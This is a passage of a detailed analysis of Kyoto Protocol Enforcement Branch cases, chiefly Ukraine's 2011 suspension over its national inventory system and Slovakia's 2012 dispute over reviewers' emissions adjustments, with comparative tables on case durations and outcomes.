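Even an ordinary margin of error in Ukraine's inventory amounted to a large number of units. Ukraine estimated the uncertainty of its 2008 emissions total at 5 per cent, which over five years comes to about 107 million units. That was more than Bulgaria emitted in a year, but only about 4 per cent of Ukraine's surplus.

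### Fifteen reviewers in Bonn

The expert review team examined Ukraine's 2010 inventory in Bonn from 30 August to 4 September 2010, using documents and written answers. The teams that reviewed Greece and Bulgaria had travelled there and met the people who compiled the inventories.

Energy accounted for 68.4 per cent of Ukraine's emissions. Ukraine had no energy balance, a table that matches the fuel a country produces and imports with the fuel it uses, for any year after 1990. The inventory's compilers also lacked complete figures for fuel use by sector for 1991 to 1997. Their estimate of natural gas consumption in 2008 was 11.6 per cent higher when they worked from total supply than when they added up what users consumed. They also left out several kinds of leak from oil and gas production.

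In industry, which produced 21.2 per cent of emissions, Ukraine treated the data for 17 categories as confidential because so few plants were involved. It told the reviewers they could see the data only during a visit to Ukraine. The rules required Ukraine to show them the data in Bonn as well, and it later agreed to provide the data if the secretariat formally asked. There was also no coke balance, so the reviewers could not tell whether the compilers had counted some coke twice, as a fuel and as an ingredient of iron.

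Ukraine had almost no data on the fluorinated gases in refrigerators, foams, fire extinguishers and aerosols. The reviewers calculated four adjustments from the average emission rates of eleven other former communist countries. The adjustments raised the estimate for hydrofluorocarbons, one family of these gases, from about 27,000 tonnes to 1.1 million. But they added only 0.3 per cent to total emissions, and Ukraine accepted them. Together with a correction for vented natural gas, the adjustments increased the reserve by 5.7 million units, about 0.2 per cent of the surplus.

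Agriculture and waste drew mostly requests for better explanations. Land and forests were the main problem. Ukraine's data tables put the forest area in 2008 at 9.96 million hectares and the accompanying report at 10.57 million, which Ukraine called a mistake in the report. The reviewers also found that Ukraine could not reliably identify the land whose carbon counted under the Protocol. In October 2010, in reply to their questions, it revised its figures for that land, often drastically:

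| Activity in 2008 | As first reported (Mt) | Revised, October 2010 (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| New forests, not yet harvested | −3.43 | −0.99 |
| New forests, harvested | −6.16 | −0.77 |
| Deforestation | 1.26 | 0.15 |
| Managed forests | −35.82 | −47.72 |

Negative figures represent carbon dioxide removed from the air. A correction to the following year's edition of UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Ukraine* puts the deforestation figure at 4.57 Mt in the 2011 inventory, thirty times the revised figure. The reviewers had good reason to distrust the earlier numbers. But Ukraine had chosen to settle its forest account only at the end of the commitment period, so these errors could not yet create units for it to sell.

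The reviewers' overall judgement was milder than the one on Bulgaria. They concluded that the national system "continued to perform most of its required functions" but needed urgent improvements. They were responding mainly to problems that Ukraine had repeatedly failed to fix. Earlier teams had already asked for the energy and coke balances, and year after year Ukraine had announced plans to estimate the missing emissions but had not carried out those plans.

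Ukraine explained that the economic crisis had left no money for the research, and that it would pay for the work by selling units. This was awkward for buyers, because they were relying on the same inventory that their money would be used to improve.

### The charges that Ukraine disputed

Ukraine rejected the conclusion about its national system and also argued that the reviewers had widened the case after questioning it. Under the review guidelines, a team could list a problem as a question of implementation only if the country had had an opportunity to correct it. The list of potential problems that Ukraine received on 4 September 2010 cited two required functions of a national system, both about the capacity to collect data. The final report cited six. The four additions were to:

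- prepare the inventory and supplementary information on time;
- use appropriate estimation methods;
- give reviewers access to archived information;
- answer reviewers' questions.

The complaint has some merit. The charge of lateness looks odd, because Ukraine had submitted its inventory by 13 April 2010, two days before the deadline, although it resubmitted parts several times. The last two charges probably surprised Ukraine less, since it had refused to hand over the confidential data. Its representatives later told the Branch that the delays came from miscommunication.

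Ukraine asked the Branch to consider only the problems on the original list, together with the findings about land. The Branch replied that whether reviewers had followed the guidelines "is not within the mandate of the enforcement branch". It had given Croatia a similar answer two years earlier. Dropping the four charges that were not on the original list would hardly have helped Ukraine, because a national system that cannot collect enough data fails its basic task, and the findings about land would have remained.

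Ukraine had a stronger complaint about the delay. The reviewers finished their report on 3 June 2011, nine months after the week in Bonn, and by then Ukraine had prepared another inventory. The Branch gave the same answer about its mandate. But the delay also helped Ukraine, which could sell units throughout.

### The hearing of August 2011

On 29 June the Branch decided to proceed, and on 24 August it heard Ukraine. Ukraine's representatives said that the new inventory took account of 107 of the reviewers' recommendations and comments, and that they had built a geographical database to identify the land that counted under the Protocol. They also said that four fully funded research projects were under way. They asked the Branch to close the case or, failing that, to wait for the first impressions of reviewers due in Ukraine on 10 October. As a last resort, they asked for a referral to the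 Facilitative Branch.

The four invited experts, two of them from the review team, were fairly optimistic. They thought Ukraine might solve the problems in its 2011 or 2012 inventory, but that nobody could confirm this without reviewing one of those inventories.

The Branch adopted its preliminary finding by consensus on 25 August. As in the Canadian case, the members considered two dates. They concluded that the unresolved problems had put Ukraine in breach when the reviewers finished their report, and that its information about later improvements was not enough for them to conclude that it had solved the problem. They expressed encouragement at the reforms, but for proof they required an in-country review together with a review of a new inventory, as they had for Greece and Bulgaria. They refused the referral because the unresolved problems concerned mandatory requirements.

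### Suspension during the review visit

Ukraine asked the Branch for a postponement on 2 September, and the Branch refused. Four weeks later, Ukraine argued the point again in its *Further Written Submission from Ukraine* (2011), asking the Branch either to defer the final decision until the new review report was out or to confirm the finding but delay its effect until then.

Ukraine's strongest argument came from the Canadian case, in which the consequences had depended on the state of the registry on the day of the decision. Ukraine asked the Branch to base its decision on current facts too. But the Branch had an independent assessment of Canada's registry, whereas the new reviewers had not yet started work in Ukraine.

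Officials also relied on the paragraph of Article 3 under which countries moving to a market economy should be allowed some flexibility, and pointed out that Ukraine had the lowest income per person of any Annex I country. The paragraph had not helped Croatia because it does not apply to emissions targets. It could in principle have covered Ukraine, whose case concerned its national system. But the paragraph leaves it to the CMP to allow flexibility, and the CMP had adopted no decision for the Branch to apply.

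Ukraine's claim that suspension gave it no incentive to comply was weaker. The provision it quoted about incentives concerns the consequences of missing an emissions target, and a country that wants to sell 2.5 billion units has an obvious incentive to regain the right to sell them.

The members confirmed their finding by consensus on 12 October 2011, in the decision published by the Compliance Committee. They noted that Ukraine's further submission, which was almost entirely legal argument, contained no new information about measures to solve the problem.

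The Branch's explanation for refusing to wait had changed since August. It had first said that the circumstances did not warrant an extension under section IX, which implies that it could have granted one. In October it said that the provision did not apply to expedited cases. This is the literal reading of the rules, but it fits poorly with the Branch's timetable. The Branch had adopted its preliminary finding eight weeks after deciding to proceed, and the expedited procedure allowed six weeks from the date the country was notified. Unless the secretariat took about two weeks to send that notice, the Branch had already missed an expedited deadline itself.

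The new reviewers arrived in Ukraine two days before the decision and stayed until 15 October. They later reported that Ukraine had demonstrated during that week that its national system worked. Ukraine was therefore probably in compliance on the day the Branch suspended it, as its officials had predicted it would be.

But waiting a few more days would not have settled the matter. In August, Ukraine had asked the Branch to wait only for the reviewers' first impressions, which they had not yet written down, checked with the rest of the team or shown to Ukraine for comment. Their finished report came out three months later. In that time Ukraine could have sold hundreds of millions of units, even though the last published review had found its system faulty, and the Branch had no power to cancel units that buyers already held. A delayed suspension would have carried the same risk. For a seller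 of this size, I think the Branch was right not to wait, although its stated reason was the weakest part of the decision.

### What the suspension stopped

Suspension blocked Ukraine from selling units and from using the quicker joint implementation procedure. Projects could still use the slower international procedure, which required a recorded assigned amount and a working registry but not a sound national system. The national system was the only condition the Branch had found Ukraine to be failing. Work at the project sites could continue, since suspension affected only the issue and transfer of credits.

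The suspension mainly hurt the Ukrainian state and investors who were waiting for credits under the quicker procedure. Ukraine was outside the EU emissions trading system, so its factories, unlike Bulgaria's, did not lose a market for spare allowances.

Buyers of government units also had some protection. The suspension did not undo earlier sales, and governments did not need to cover their emissions until after 2012, so a government with a contract for later delivery could usually wait. Buyers had 48 days' warning between the preliminary finding and the final decision. During that time, the procedures did not prevent Ukraine from selling units or buyers from taking delivery early.

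The suspension seems unlikely to have had a lasting effect on prices. The Branch had removed the largest surplus in any of its cases so far, but only temporarily, and buyers could expect the units to return before they needed them. If the suspension had lasted until the final accounting, countries counting on Ukrainian units would have had to look elsewhere at once, and the effect might have been much larger.

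### Back in 149 days

Ukraine submitted its compliance plan on 7 December 2011, five weeks early. The Branch accepted it two weeks later, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee. The Branch had found fault with the first plans from Greece, Bulgaria and Croatia. The new review report followed on 13 January 2012 and raised no question of implementation. Ukraine asked for reinstatement ten days later.

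The members were not ready to agree. In UNFCCC's *Decision to Defer the Adoption of a Decision* (2012), they listed passages in the report that seemed to conflict. The reviewers had concluded that the national system performed its functions, but that its work on land and forests needed further improvement. They had recommended that Ukraine use its geographical database for land no later than 2014. Ukraine had presented this same database to the Branch in August 2011 as the solution to the problem.

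On 10 February the Branch therefore postponed its decision to question two members of the review team. The reviewers explained in March that Ukraine would need the database for accurate accounting at the end of the commitment period. Until then Ukraine could use other sources, as it had in the 2011 inventory, provided the data were consistent. The remaining measures in the plan would improve the figures, but the system could perform its functions without them.

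This satisfied the members, who restored Ukraine's eligibility by consensus on 9 March 2012, as the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee recorded. They urged Ukraine to carry out the rest of its plan, parts of which would not be complete until the 2013 inventory. The suspension had lasted 149 days, including 93 days waiting for the review report and 28 days of postponement. The suspensions of Greece, Bulgaria and Romania each lasted at least 210 days. Ukraine's was shorter largely because its review visit was already under way when the suspension began.

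Reinstatement also nearly failed for lack of a quorum. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2012), the Branch had to collect further votes electronically because too few members attended the March meeting. The rules required eight, but only seven of the nine people who adopted the decision are listed as having taken part in the discussion. Without the electronic votes, Ukraine would have remained suspended even though the members present had agreed that it had solved the problem.

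### The second case, 2016–2017

Ukraine came before the Branch again over its final accounts for the first commitment period. To show that it had met its target, a country had to move enough units into a retirement account in its registry to cover its five years of emissions, then submit a closing report. The Climate Litigation Database describes the case as being about Ukraine's failure to submit that report.

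Ukraine apparently had enough units to meet its target but had not completed the accounting that would prove it. According to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*, UN data showed that the country needed to move about half of the units it held.

Reviewers reported on 19 April 2016. On 7 September, the Branch confirmed that Ukraine had breached Article 7 of the Protocol, which covers the information countries must supply to show compliance (UNFCCC 2020). Ukraine submitted a plan on 6 December, and the Branch declared the matter resolved on 6 September 2017.

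## Slovakia and Kazakhstan: disputes over corrected emissions figures

In 2012 Slovakia became the first country to ask the Enforcement Branch to rule on how much a source had emitted. Croatia had disputed its base-year figure only on legal grounds. An expert review team had visited Slovakia in August 2011 and replaced 14 of its estimates for 2008 and 2009 with adjustments, which are conservative figures calculated by the team. Slovakia rejected all 14, whereas Greece had accepted its adjustments by staying silent and Ukraine had agreed to its adjustments.

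### How reviewers calculated an adjustment

Under Decision 20/CMP.1, reviewers adjusted a faulty emissions estimate by replacing it, or the faulty part of it, and multiplying the replacement by a conservativeness factor.

For the replacement, they went down a list of five methods and used the first for which they had data:

1. multiply the activity, such as fuel burned, by a standard emission factor from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC);
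2. extrapolate from the country's own estimates for other years;
3. extrapolate with the help of a related quantity, called a driver;
4. infer the figure from another gas or source in the same inventory;
5. apply the average emission rate of a group of similar countries.

Reviewers were to prefer the country's own data wherever those data had not caused the problem. The conservativeness factor came from tables and was larger for gases that are harder to estimate. For road transport in a commitment-period year, it was 1.02 for carbon dioxide, 1.12 for methane and 1.21 for nitrous oxide.

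The largest Slovak adjustment was for nitrous oxide from petrol in 2008. The reviewers took Slovakia's own figure for petrol consumption, 28,540 terajoules, and the IPCC's standard factor of 20 kg of nitrous oxide per terajoule. They then applied a conservativeness factor, which raised the standard factor by 21 per cent to 24.2 kg and gave 690.7 tonnes of nitrous oxide. The Protocol counted each tonne of nitrous oxide as 310 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the adjusted estimate was 214,107 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Slovakia had reported 36,289 tonnes, based on a factor of about 4 kg. The conservativeness factor accounted for about 37,000 tonnes of the difference, and the switch to the standard factor for the rest.

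If the calculation for a commitment-period year gave a lower figure than the country's own, even with the conservativeness factor applied, the reviewers had to keep the country's figure.

### When adjustments cost a country its eligibility

Under Decision 15/CMP.1, a country lost its eligibility to trade if adjustments raised its emissions for any single year by more than 7 per cent above the total it had submitted. It also lost eligibility if these yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over all the years reviewed so far in the commitment period.

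The second test caught countries whose errors were moderate but persistent. A country with adjustments of 4.1 per cent a year would pass the first test every year but fail the second in the fifth year. With adjustments of 6.9 per cent a year, it would fail the second test in the third year.

Slovakia was far below both limits. Its adjustments came to 0.82 per cent for 2008 and 0.81 per cent for 2009, a cumulative total of 1.63 per cent. It would have failed the single-year test for 2008 only if the adjustments had reached about 3.4 Mt, more than eight times what the reviewers proposed.

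Because the limits were percentages, large emitters could make much larger errors without exceeding them. Seven per cent of Ukraine's 2008 emissions was about 30 Mt, more than three fifths of Slovakia's total that year. Also, only faults that reviewers had turned into an adjustment counted towards the limits. Ukraine's missing energy balances cast doubt on the figures for its largest sector but added nothing to its percentage. The Branch had to rely on the rules about national systems for faults of that kind.

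### What Slovakia and the reviewers disagreed about

Nine of the adjustments concerned road transport and the other five fluorinated gases. The figures below, from the review report published by the UNFCCC, are for 2008, in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Source | Slovakia | Reviewers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, nitrous oxide | 36.3 | 214.1 | 177.8 |
| Diesel, carbon dioxide | 4,321.7 | 4,401.9 | 80.2 |
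| Diesel, nitrous oxide | 28.4 | 88.4 | 60.0 |
| Petrol, carbon dioxide | 2,074.8 | 2,103.8 | 29.0 |
| Other road fuels (five estimates) | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Foams | 0.01 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| Aerosols and inhalers | none | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Fire extinguishers (two estimates) | none | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Solvents | none | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Together the gaps came to 396,000 tonnes for 2008 and, for the same sources, 350,000 tonnes for 2009. Slovakia was emitting far less than its target allowed, so the adjustments would have reduced its surplus without endangering its compliance. They would also have raised Slovakia's commitment period reserve by about 1.75 million units, five times the gap for 2009.

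### Road transport: a model that nobody explained

Slovakia estimated its traffic emissions with COPERT IV, a European computer model that uses the types of vehicle on the road and how people drive them. A new version of the model had lowered the emission factors for petrol. For 2008, the methane factor was 17.8 per cent lower and the nitrous oxide factor 20.5 per cent lower than in the previous year's inventory. When the reviewers asked why, the Slovak experts could not explain the change because the model produced the factors itself.

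In October 2011, Slovakia sent new estimates for every year since 1990, using a still later version of the model, to make the series consistent. This gave the reviewers more changes to check. Slovakia had also changed its carbon dioxide estimates and its fuel data, and the reviewers found that the fuel data disagreed with other figures, including the national statistical office's. They still lacked the model's inputs, such as the number and age of vehicles, their average speed and the distance they travelled. Under decision 20/CMP.1, insufficient transparency was enough to start an adjustment, even if nobody had shown that the estimate was too low.

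Slovakia admitted in its comments on the draft report that it had not explained itself well. But it denied that this meant it had underestimated emissions, and asked for "more robust reasoning".

Slovakia's first argument was that the reviewers' own method sometimes gave lower results than its model, which it took as a sign that the model did not understate emissions. This happened for methane from petrol and diesel and for carbon dioxide from two minor fuels, and the reviewers had dropped the adjustment in those cases. The argument has some force, though the nitrous oxide figures, where the two methods differed most, could still have been wrong.

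Officials also pointed out that their factor for carbon dioxide from diesel was already above the IPCC's standard value, but the reviewers had still raised it. The arithmetic supports them, because without the 2 per cent conservativeness factor the reviewers' estimate for diesel would have been 4,315,600 tonnes, about 6,000 below Slovakia's. Their estimate for carbon dioxide from petrol would also have been lower than Slovakia's. The conservativeness factor, in effect a penalty for an unexplained number, was therefore the only reason for these two adjustments, which together added 109,000 tonnes. The reviewers had followed the guidance, which told them to apply the factor before comparing the two figures.

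Their third objection was that the reviewers had replaced a detailed model with a crude method. Carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel vehicles burn, so a standard factor works well for them. Nitrous oxide emissions also depend on the engine and exhaust system, which is why countries use models such as COPERT. The reviewers were suspicious of the nitrous oxide factor because it had fallen by a fifth, and they raised it sixfold. If they had used the previous year's factor and added the 21 per cent, their estimate for petrol would have been about 51,000 tonnes, which is about 14,000 above Slovakia's figure instead of 178,000. But the guidance ranked the IPCC's standard values ahead of a country's earlier factors.

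The IPCC had no standard factors for biofuels, so the reviewers averaged the rates of other European countries. Their average for methane was 12.7 kg per terajoule. Bulgaria's rate was 153.7, and the next highest, Monaco's, was 19.4. Slovak officials calculated that leaving out Bulgaria would lower the average to 4.9, below Slovakia's own 6.0, in which case there would have been nothing to adjust. The reviewers also mistakenly multiplied by 1.21, the conservativeness factor for nitrous oxide, instead of 1.12, the methane factor in their own table. The error made a difference of less than 60 tonnes, but it shows that reviewers' figures needed checking too.

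### Fluorinated gases: emissions reported as absent

The reviewers had a much better case on the fluorinated gases. Slovakia had reported that several uses of these gases did not occur in the country. The reviewers thought this unlikely, because most developed countries, including neighbours with similar economies, had such emissions. They asked for confirmation during the visit and got no clear answer.

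In October 2011, Slovakia estimated that foams released about 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The reviewers noted that this left out gas leaking from foam installed in earlier years. They used the last of the five methods and calculated an average of 3.64 kg per person a year from eight former communist countries. For 5.4 million Slovaks, that came to 19,700 tonnes a year, or 23,900 after the conservativeness factor.

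The average was a weak guide because the eight rates ranged from 0.25 kg in Slovenia to 13.87 kg in Bulgaria, and Bulgaria and Poland together contributed three quarters of the sum. The reviewers reasoned that Slovakia probably had such emissions because it was one of the richer countries in the group. But Slovenia and the Czech Republic, the two richest, had the lowest rates for foam. The figures for two other sources were each based on a single country, the Czech Republic for solvents and Romania for one of the gases in fire extinguishers.

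Slovakia made these objections in April 2012, and put forward new estimates of its own:

| Source, 2008 (tonnes) | Slovakia's inventory | Reviewers | Slovakia, April 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foams | 14 | 23,854 | 2,019 |
| Aerosols and inhalers | none | 15,546 | 6,591 |
| Fire extinguishers | none | 4,363 | none |
| Solvents | none | 2,229 | none |

Slovakia's new estimate for foams was more than a hundred times its original figure, and over four fifths of it came from the older foam that the reviewers had said was missing. For inhalers, Slovakia had first reported no emissions, but it now reported 6,591 tonnes after counting the containers listed in a report by the state drug agency. The reviewers were right that these emissions existed, but their replacement figures were probably far too high. The April estimate for foams was 0.37 kg per person, between the Czech and Hungarian rates,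 and seems the most plausible of the three estimates.

### How the Branch settled the numbers

The dispute reached the Branch together with questions about Slovakia's national system. The Branch's members received written notice of the dispute on 17 May 2012 (UNFCCC, 2012), which started a separate twelve-week limit ending on 9 August. They decided to handle it alongside the questions about the national system, on the expedited timetable, and ruled on 14 July, after eight weeks and two days.

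So the Branch met the time limit with almost four weeks to spare, but the limit covered only the last stage of the dispute. Slovakia had expected the draft review report on 5 December 2011 and received it on 20 March 2012. Officials complained that this was too late to use all the recommendations in that year's inventory. The ruling came almost eleven months after the reviewers' visit.

The Branch heard Slovakia on 10 and 11 July and took advice from two experts, one of whom had been on the review team. According to the UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012), the Slovak delegation now explained the values it had used in the traffic model. The experts advised that, given this information, the nine road transport adjustments "were no longer necessary", and the Branch agreed. It ordered the secretariat to record Slovakia's revised estimates of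 October 2011.

On the fluorinated gases, the experts said that reviewers could take national circumstances into account if a country explained them adequately. Slovakia then accepted all five adjustments at the hearing, and the Branch applied them without having to decide who was right. Slovakia gave up little by accepting, because it could submit better estimates with a later inventory, up to the one for 2012, and these would replace the adjustments if a future review team approved them. It had already included its new estimates for foams and inhalers in the inventory it submitted in 2012.

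Slovakia had thus avoided 350,000 of the 396,000 tonnes for 2008, and 304,000 of the 350,000 for 2009.

For each group of sources, the Branch recorded either Slovakia's figures or the reviewers', without recalculating any estimate. It asked whether the reason for adjusting still applied on the day of the decision, not whether the reviewers had followed the guidance when they made their adjustments, and it considered evidence that the reviewers had never seen. The reviewers had adjusted the road transport estimates because they could not see how Slovakia had reached them. The Branch found the information "sufficiently transparent" and so recorded Slovakia's figures.

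The ruling was more about explanation than accuracy. The Branch did not say that Slovakia's nitrous oxide factor was correct, or that the reviewers' was too high. It also left out the discrepancies in the fuel data, which the reviewers had given as another reason for their adjustments. This probably made little difference to the total, since Slovakia's revisions had changed the fuel figures by less than 0.1 per cent. The Branch did not answer Slovakia's complaints about the conservativeness factor and the choice of comparison countries either.

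Considering new evidence makes sense when the aim is an accurate record, because otherwise a wrong figure would have stood only because officials replied late. But it also meant that a country lost little by answering reviewers late. The experts remarked that Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions properly in 2011. Instead, it gave its explanation at a hearing, before ten members with a legal remit and two technical advisers, in a week when they also had to judge its national system. A review team would have been better placed to test the model's inputs.

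It is also unclear from the decision what the Branch would have done if it had distrusted both figures. Its task was to resolve a disagreement about "whether" to apply adjustments, which suggests that it could only accept or reject the reviewers' number. If Slovakia had insisted on its April estimate for foams, the Branch might have had to choose between 14 tonnes and 23,854 tonnes when the best available figure was about 2,000 tonnes.

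### A breach without a suspension

The reviewers had treated the unexplained estimates as signs of a weak national system. They listed seven functions that it did not fully perform, including allocating responsibilities, controlling quality and answering reviewers' questions. The inventory depended heavily on outside experts and on "their personal networks of contacts" for data. Some of these experts, notably those on fluorinated gases, were unavailable during the review week. The reviewers received one set of replies on the Friday morning, shortly before they were due to present their findings.

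Slovakia had promised improvements, with a letter from its environment minister. The reviewers thought the plan lacked clear objectives and a timetable. They also doubted the value of some measures, such as a quality certificate for the national system, because the institute that ran it already had one. Slovak officials replied that they had chosen realistic steps over "empty promises".

On the same day as its decision on the adjustments, the Branch adopted a preliminary finding about Slovakia's national system. As UNFCCC recorded in the Compliance Committee's annual report, the members found that Slovakia had a national system, but that some of its functions had been partly impaired during the 2011 review. This breached the Protocol's rules on national systems but not the conditions for eligibility, so Slovakia had to submit a plan and could continue trading.

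In the earlier cases, a finding against a national system had always led to suspension. Suspension was automatic once a country failed an eligibility condition, so the members used their discretion in deciding whether the condition had been met. The result seems sensible for a country whose main failing was slow and incomplete answers. It is harder to reconcile with the Ukrainian case nine months earlier, in which the Branch suspended the country even though reviewers had concluded that its system still performed most of its functions. Ukraine's missing energy data were a more serious fault, but the Branch had no standard for how impaired a system had to be to count as inadequate.

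Slovakia did not contest the finding, which became final on 17 August 2012. The Branch accepted Slovakia's plan in October but waited for the next review report before closing the case. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the decision that resolved the remaining questions was made on 4 July 2013.

### Kazakhstan and the second commitment period

Kazakhstan's case, the eleventh on the UNFCCC's list, concerned adjustments to the carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide figures in the inventory it submitted in 2017. The rules of the second commitment period set out the possible consequences of such adjustments, regardless of how the Branch judged the individual figures.

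Kazakhstan had no binding target in the first period. The 2012 Doha Amendment limited its emissions in the second period, 2013 to 2020, to 95 per cent of their 1990 level, so its assigned amount for the eight years was 7.6 times its base-year emissions. An adjustment that removed 1 Mt from the 1990 figure would therefore have reduced the assigned amount by 7.6 million units, whereas one that added 1 Mt to a later year would have required one million more units. The 2017 submission ran to 2015, so it covered the first three years of the period. If the limits from the first period still applied, three adjustments averaging 6.7 per cent would have been enough to exceed the cumulative limit.

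The amendment also cancelled any part of a country's assigned amount that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010. This provision targeted countries whose emissions had collapsed after 1990, and it made their figures for those three years at least as important to them as their base-year figures.

But eligibility was worth much less than it had been to Bulgaria or Ukraine. Canada had left the Protocol, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia had taken no targets for the second period, so few governments were left to sell to. The Doha Amendment did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed. Until then Kazakhstan's limit was not legally binding, and in practice a disputed estimate mainly affected the country's official emissions record.

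## What the proceedings have in common and where they differ

Six of the twelve proceedings on the UNFCCC's list concerned a country's national system, and five of those ended in suspension. The table follows the order of the list.

| Country and year | Condition at issue | What the country contested | Days to decision | Outcome | Days suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2007 | National system | Facts: whether the new team could do the work | 108 | Suspended | 210 |
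| Canada, 2008 | National registry | Law: whether the Branch could judge a past breach | 62 | Closed without consequences | 0 |
| Croatia, 2009 | Assigned amount | Law: whether a Convention decision applied under the Protocol | 91 | Suspended | 804 |
| Bulgaria, 2010 | National system | Facts: whether its repairs had worked | 111 | Suspended | 221 |
| Romania, 2011 | National system | – | 108 | Suspended | 321 |
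| Ukraine, 2011 | National system | Facts and law: its repairs, and the scope of the charges | 131 | Suspended | 149 |
| Lithuania, 2011 | National system | Facts: whether it had repaired the system | 105 | Suspended | 308 |
| Slovakia, 2012 | National system and 14 adjustments | Method: the reviewers' replacement figures | 101 | Breach found, nine adjustments dropped | 0 |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Final accounts for the first period | – | 141 | Breach found, plan required | – |
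| Monaco, 2018 | Late inventory reports | – | 160 | Breach found, plan required | – |
| Kazakhstan, by 2020 | Adjusted emissions estimates | Method | – | – | – |
| Liechtenstein, 2024 | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means no value is given. Days to decision run from the Compliance Committee's receipt of the question to the final decision. For Bulgaria, Romania and Lithuania, the count instead starts when the secretariat received the question, usually a day or a weekend earlier. For Ukraine and Monaco, it starts on the date of the review report.

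### Lithuania, Monaco and Liechtenstein

Lithuania's case was one of three that arose from inventories submitted in 2010. The Branch received Lithuania's reply to the preliminary finding on 19 December 2011 and suspended the country by consensus two days later (UNFCCC, 2011). Lithuania's plan arrived six days late, and the Branch accepted it in May 2012.

In June, Lithuania sent a progress report and asked for reinstatement. The Branch refused on 14 July because it concluded that the question of implementation still existed. In the other suspensions it had at most put off an answer. A refusal normally restarted the expedited procedure, but the Branch let Lithuania ask it not to, and on 31 July it granted the request and agreed to wait for a new in-country review. According to UNFCCC's annual report for 2012, reviewers carried out an expedited review on 28 and 29 September. Their report of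 11 October found the question fully resolved, and the Branch restored Lithuania's eligibility on 24 October (UNFCCC, 2012).

Monaco's fault was late reporting. Reviewers of its 2017 submission pointed to significant delays in its inventory reports, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Monaco under the Kyoto Protocol*. In 2010 the Facilitative Branch had already written to Monaco about a different overdue report, its fifth national communication. The Enforcement Branch confirmed the breach on 30 August 2018. Monaco sent its plan more than six weeks early, and the Branch assessed it in 26 days, within its four-week target. UNFCCC's annual report for the period from September 2019 lists the case alongside Kazakhstan's, so it was still open more than a year after the final decision.

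Liechtenstein's case dates from 2024, more than three years after the second commitment period ended. By then there was hardly anything left to trade, so the case probably concerned the final accounts. The right of appeal is clearest in disputes about whether a country has met its target.

### When the Branch departed from its reviewers

The Branch overruled reviewers on a figure only once, when it dropped nine of Slovakia's fourteen adjustments after Slovakia gave explanations that the review team had never received. In the Canadian case, the Branch closed the proceedings but confirmed that the reviewers had been right about the registry in April 2008. In the eight cases up to 2012, it never dismissed a question at the preliminary examination as trivial or unsupported.

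This record could mean that the Branch deferred to reviewers or that reviewers raised only strong cases, and there is good evidence for the second explanation. Of the 36 reviews of 2011 inventories that the Committee received in the year to October 2012, only Slovakia's contained a question of implementation. Review teams had usually argued with a country for months before listing a problem, and weak complaints would have dropped out in that time. Greece's case had the weakest evidence of actual failure, and it was the only one of the eight in which a member voted against the final decision.

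The Branch was more independent in deciding the consequences of a fault. It let Slovakia keep trading although reviewers had listed seven functions that its national system did not fully perform.

The enforcement branch also questioned reviewers more sharply when they cleared a country than when they accused one. It delayed Ukraine's reinstatement despite a favourable report and criticised the report that cleared Bulgaria. The procedure probably encouraged this. An accused country argued against the reviewers' report, so the members heard objections without having to look for them. Neither the secretariat nor the review team acted as prosecutor, so the members had to raise any doubts about a favourable report themselves.

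### Evidence that changed a result

Countries sent the Branch a great deal of material, and most of it made no difference to the finding. Greece's punctual inventory and the reforms that Bulgaria and Ukraine described did not prevent suspension. The evidence that did change a result had nearly always passed through someone other than the country:

- Canada avoided a finding with an independent assessment of its registry.
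- Greece, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Lithuania regained eligibility after reviewers had visited and reported that the national system worked.
- Slovakia won on road transport with its own explanation, but the Branch relied on two experts who had found it sufficient.

Romania and Lithuania both submitted progress reports when they asked for reinstatement, Romania in March 2012 and Lithuania three months later. The Branch took expert advice on both requests and decided them at the same meeting in July, reinstating Romania on the 13th and refusing Lithuania on the 14th. So a request with a progress report could succeed, but the report was not enough by itself.

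Legal arguments never prevented a finding of non-compliance, even in Croatia's case, where they were most substantial. This is partly because most cases before the Branch concerned whether an institution worked, a question that treaty interpretation could not settle.

A country therefore helped itself most by arranging an outside test early. Canada could do this because a registry test existed and took only weeks. A country whose national system was in doubt needed a review visit, which only the secretariat and the reviewers could provide.

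### Quick to suspend, slow to reinstate

In the six cases that ended in suspension, the Branch took between 91 and 131 days to decide, with a median of 108. The suspensions all lasted longer, between 149 and 804 days, with a median of about 265. The typical suspension lasted about two and a half times as long as the typical decision took.

Croatia's 804 days were mostly its own choice, while the other five countries mainly waited for reviewers. The procedure set deadlines for each of the Branch's steps before a suspension, but none for a return visit or the report on it.

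Reviewers issued their reports 95 days after arriving in Ukraine, 56 days after arriving in Bulgaria and 13 days after arriving in Lithuania. At Lithuania's pace, Bulgaria's suspension could have been about six weeks shorter and Ukraine's almost twelve weeks shorter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two-day Lithuanian visit served only to settle the open question, while the teams in Sofia and Kyiv were also reviewing a whole inventory. But a suspended country needs the narrower review, and the Lithuanian case shows that reviewers could do one quickly. The Branch had already decided five other suspensions before reviewers tried this kind of review.

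### Countries that never appeared

The Branch never heard a case against Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom or Russia. It also heard no case about a country's emissions target during the first commitment period, so it never judged Canada's target.

The Facilitative Branch could have warned Canada much earlier. It first used its early-warning power on 9 February 2012, when it wrote to Canada with less than eleven months left in the commitment period. In the letter, printed in UNFCCC's annual report, the branch cited projected emissions 21 per cent above the base year against a target 6 per cent below it, and noted that Canada had not indicated how it planned to close the gap. Canada replied in April that there was "little value in further engagement" because it would no longer be a party when its compliance was assessed. The branch published the letters and closed the matter in October.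 It had also considered Austria, Croatia and Italy, but decided it lacked the information to warn any of them.

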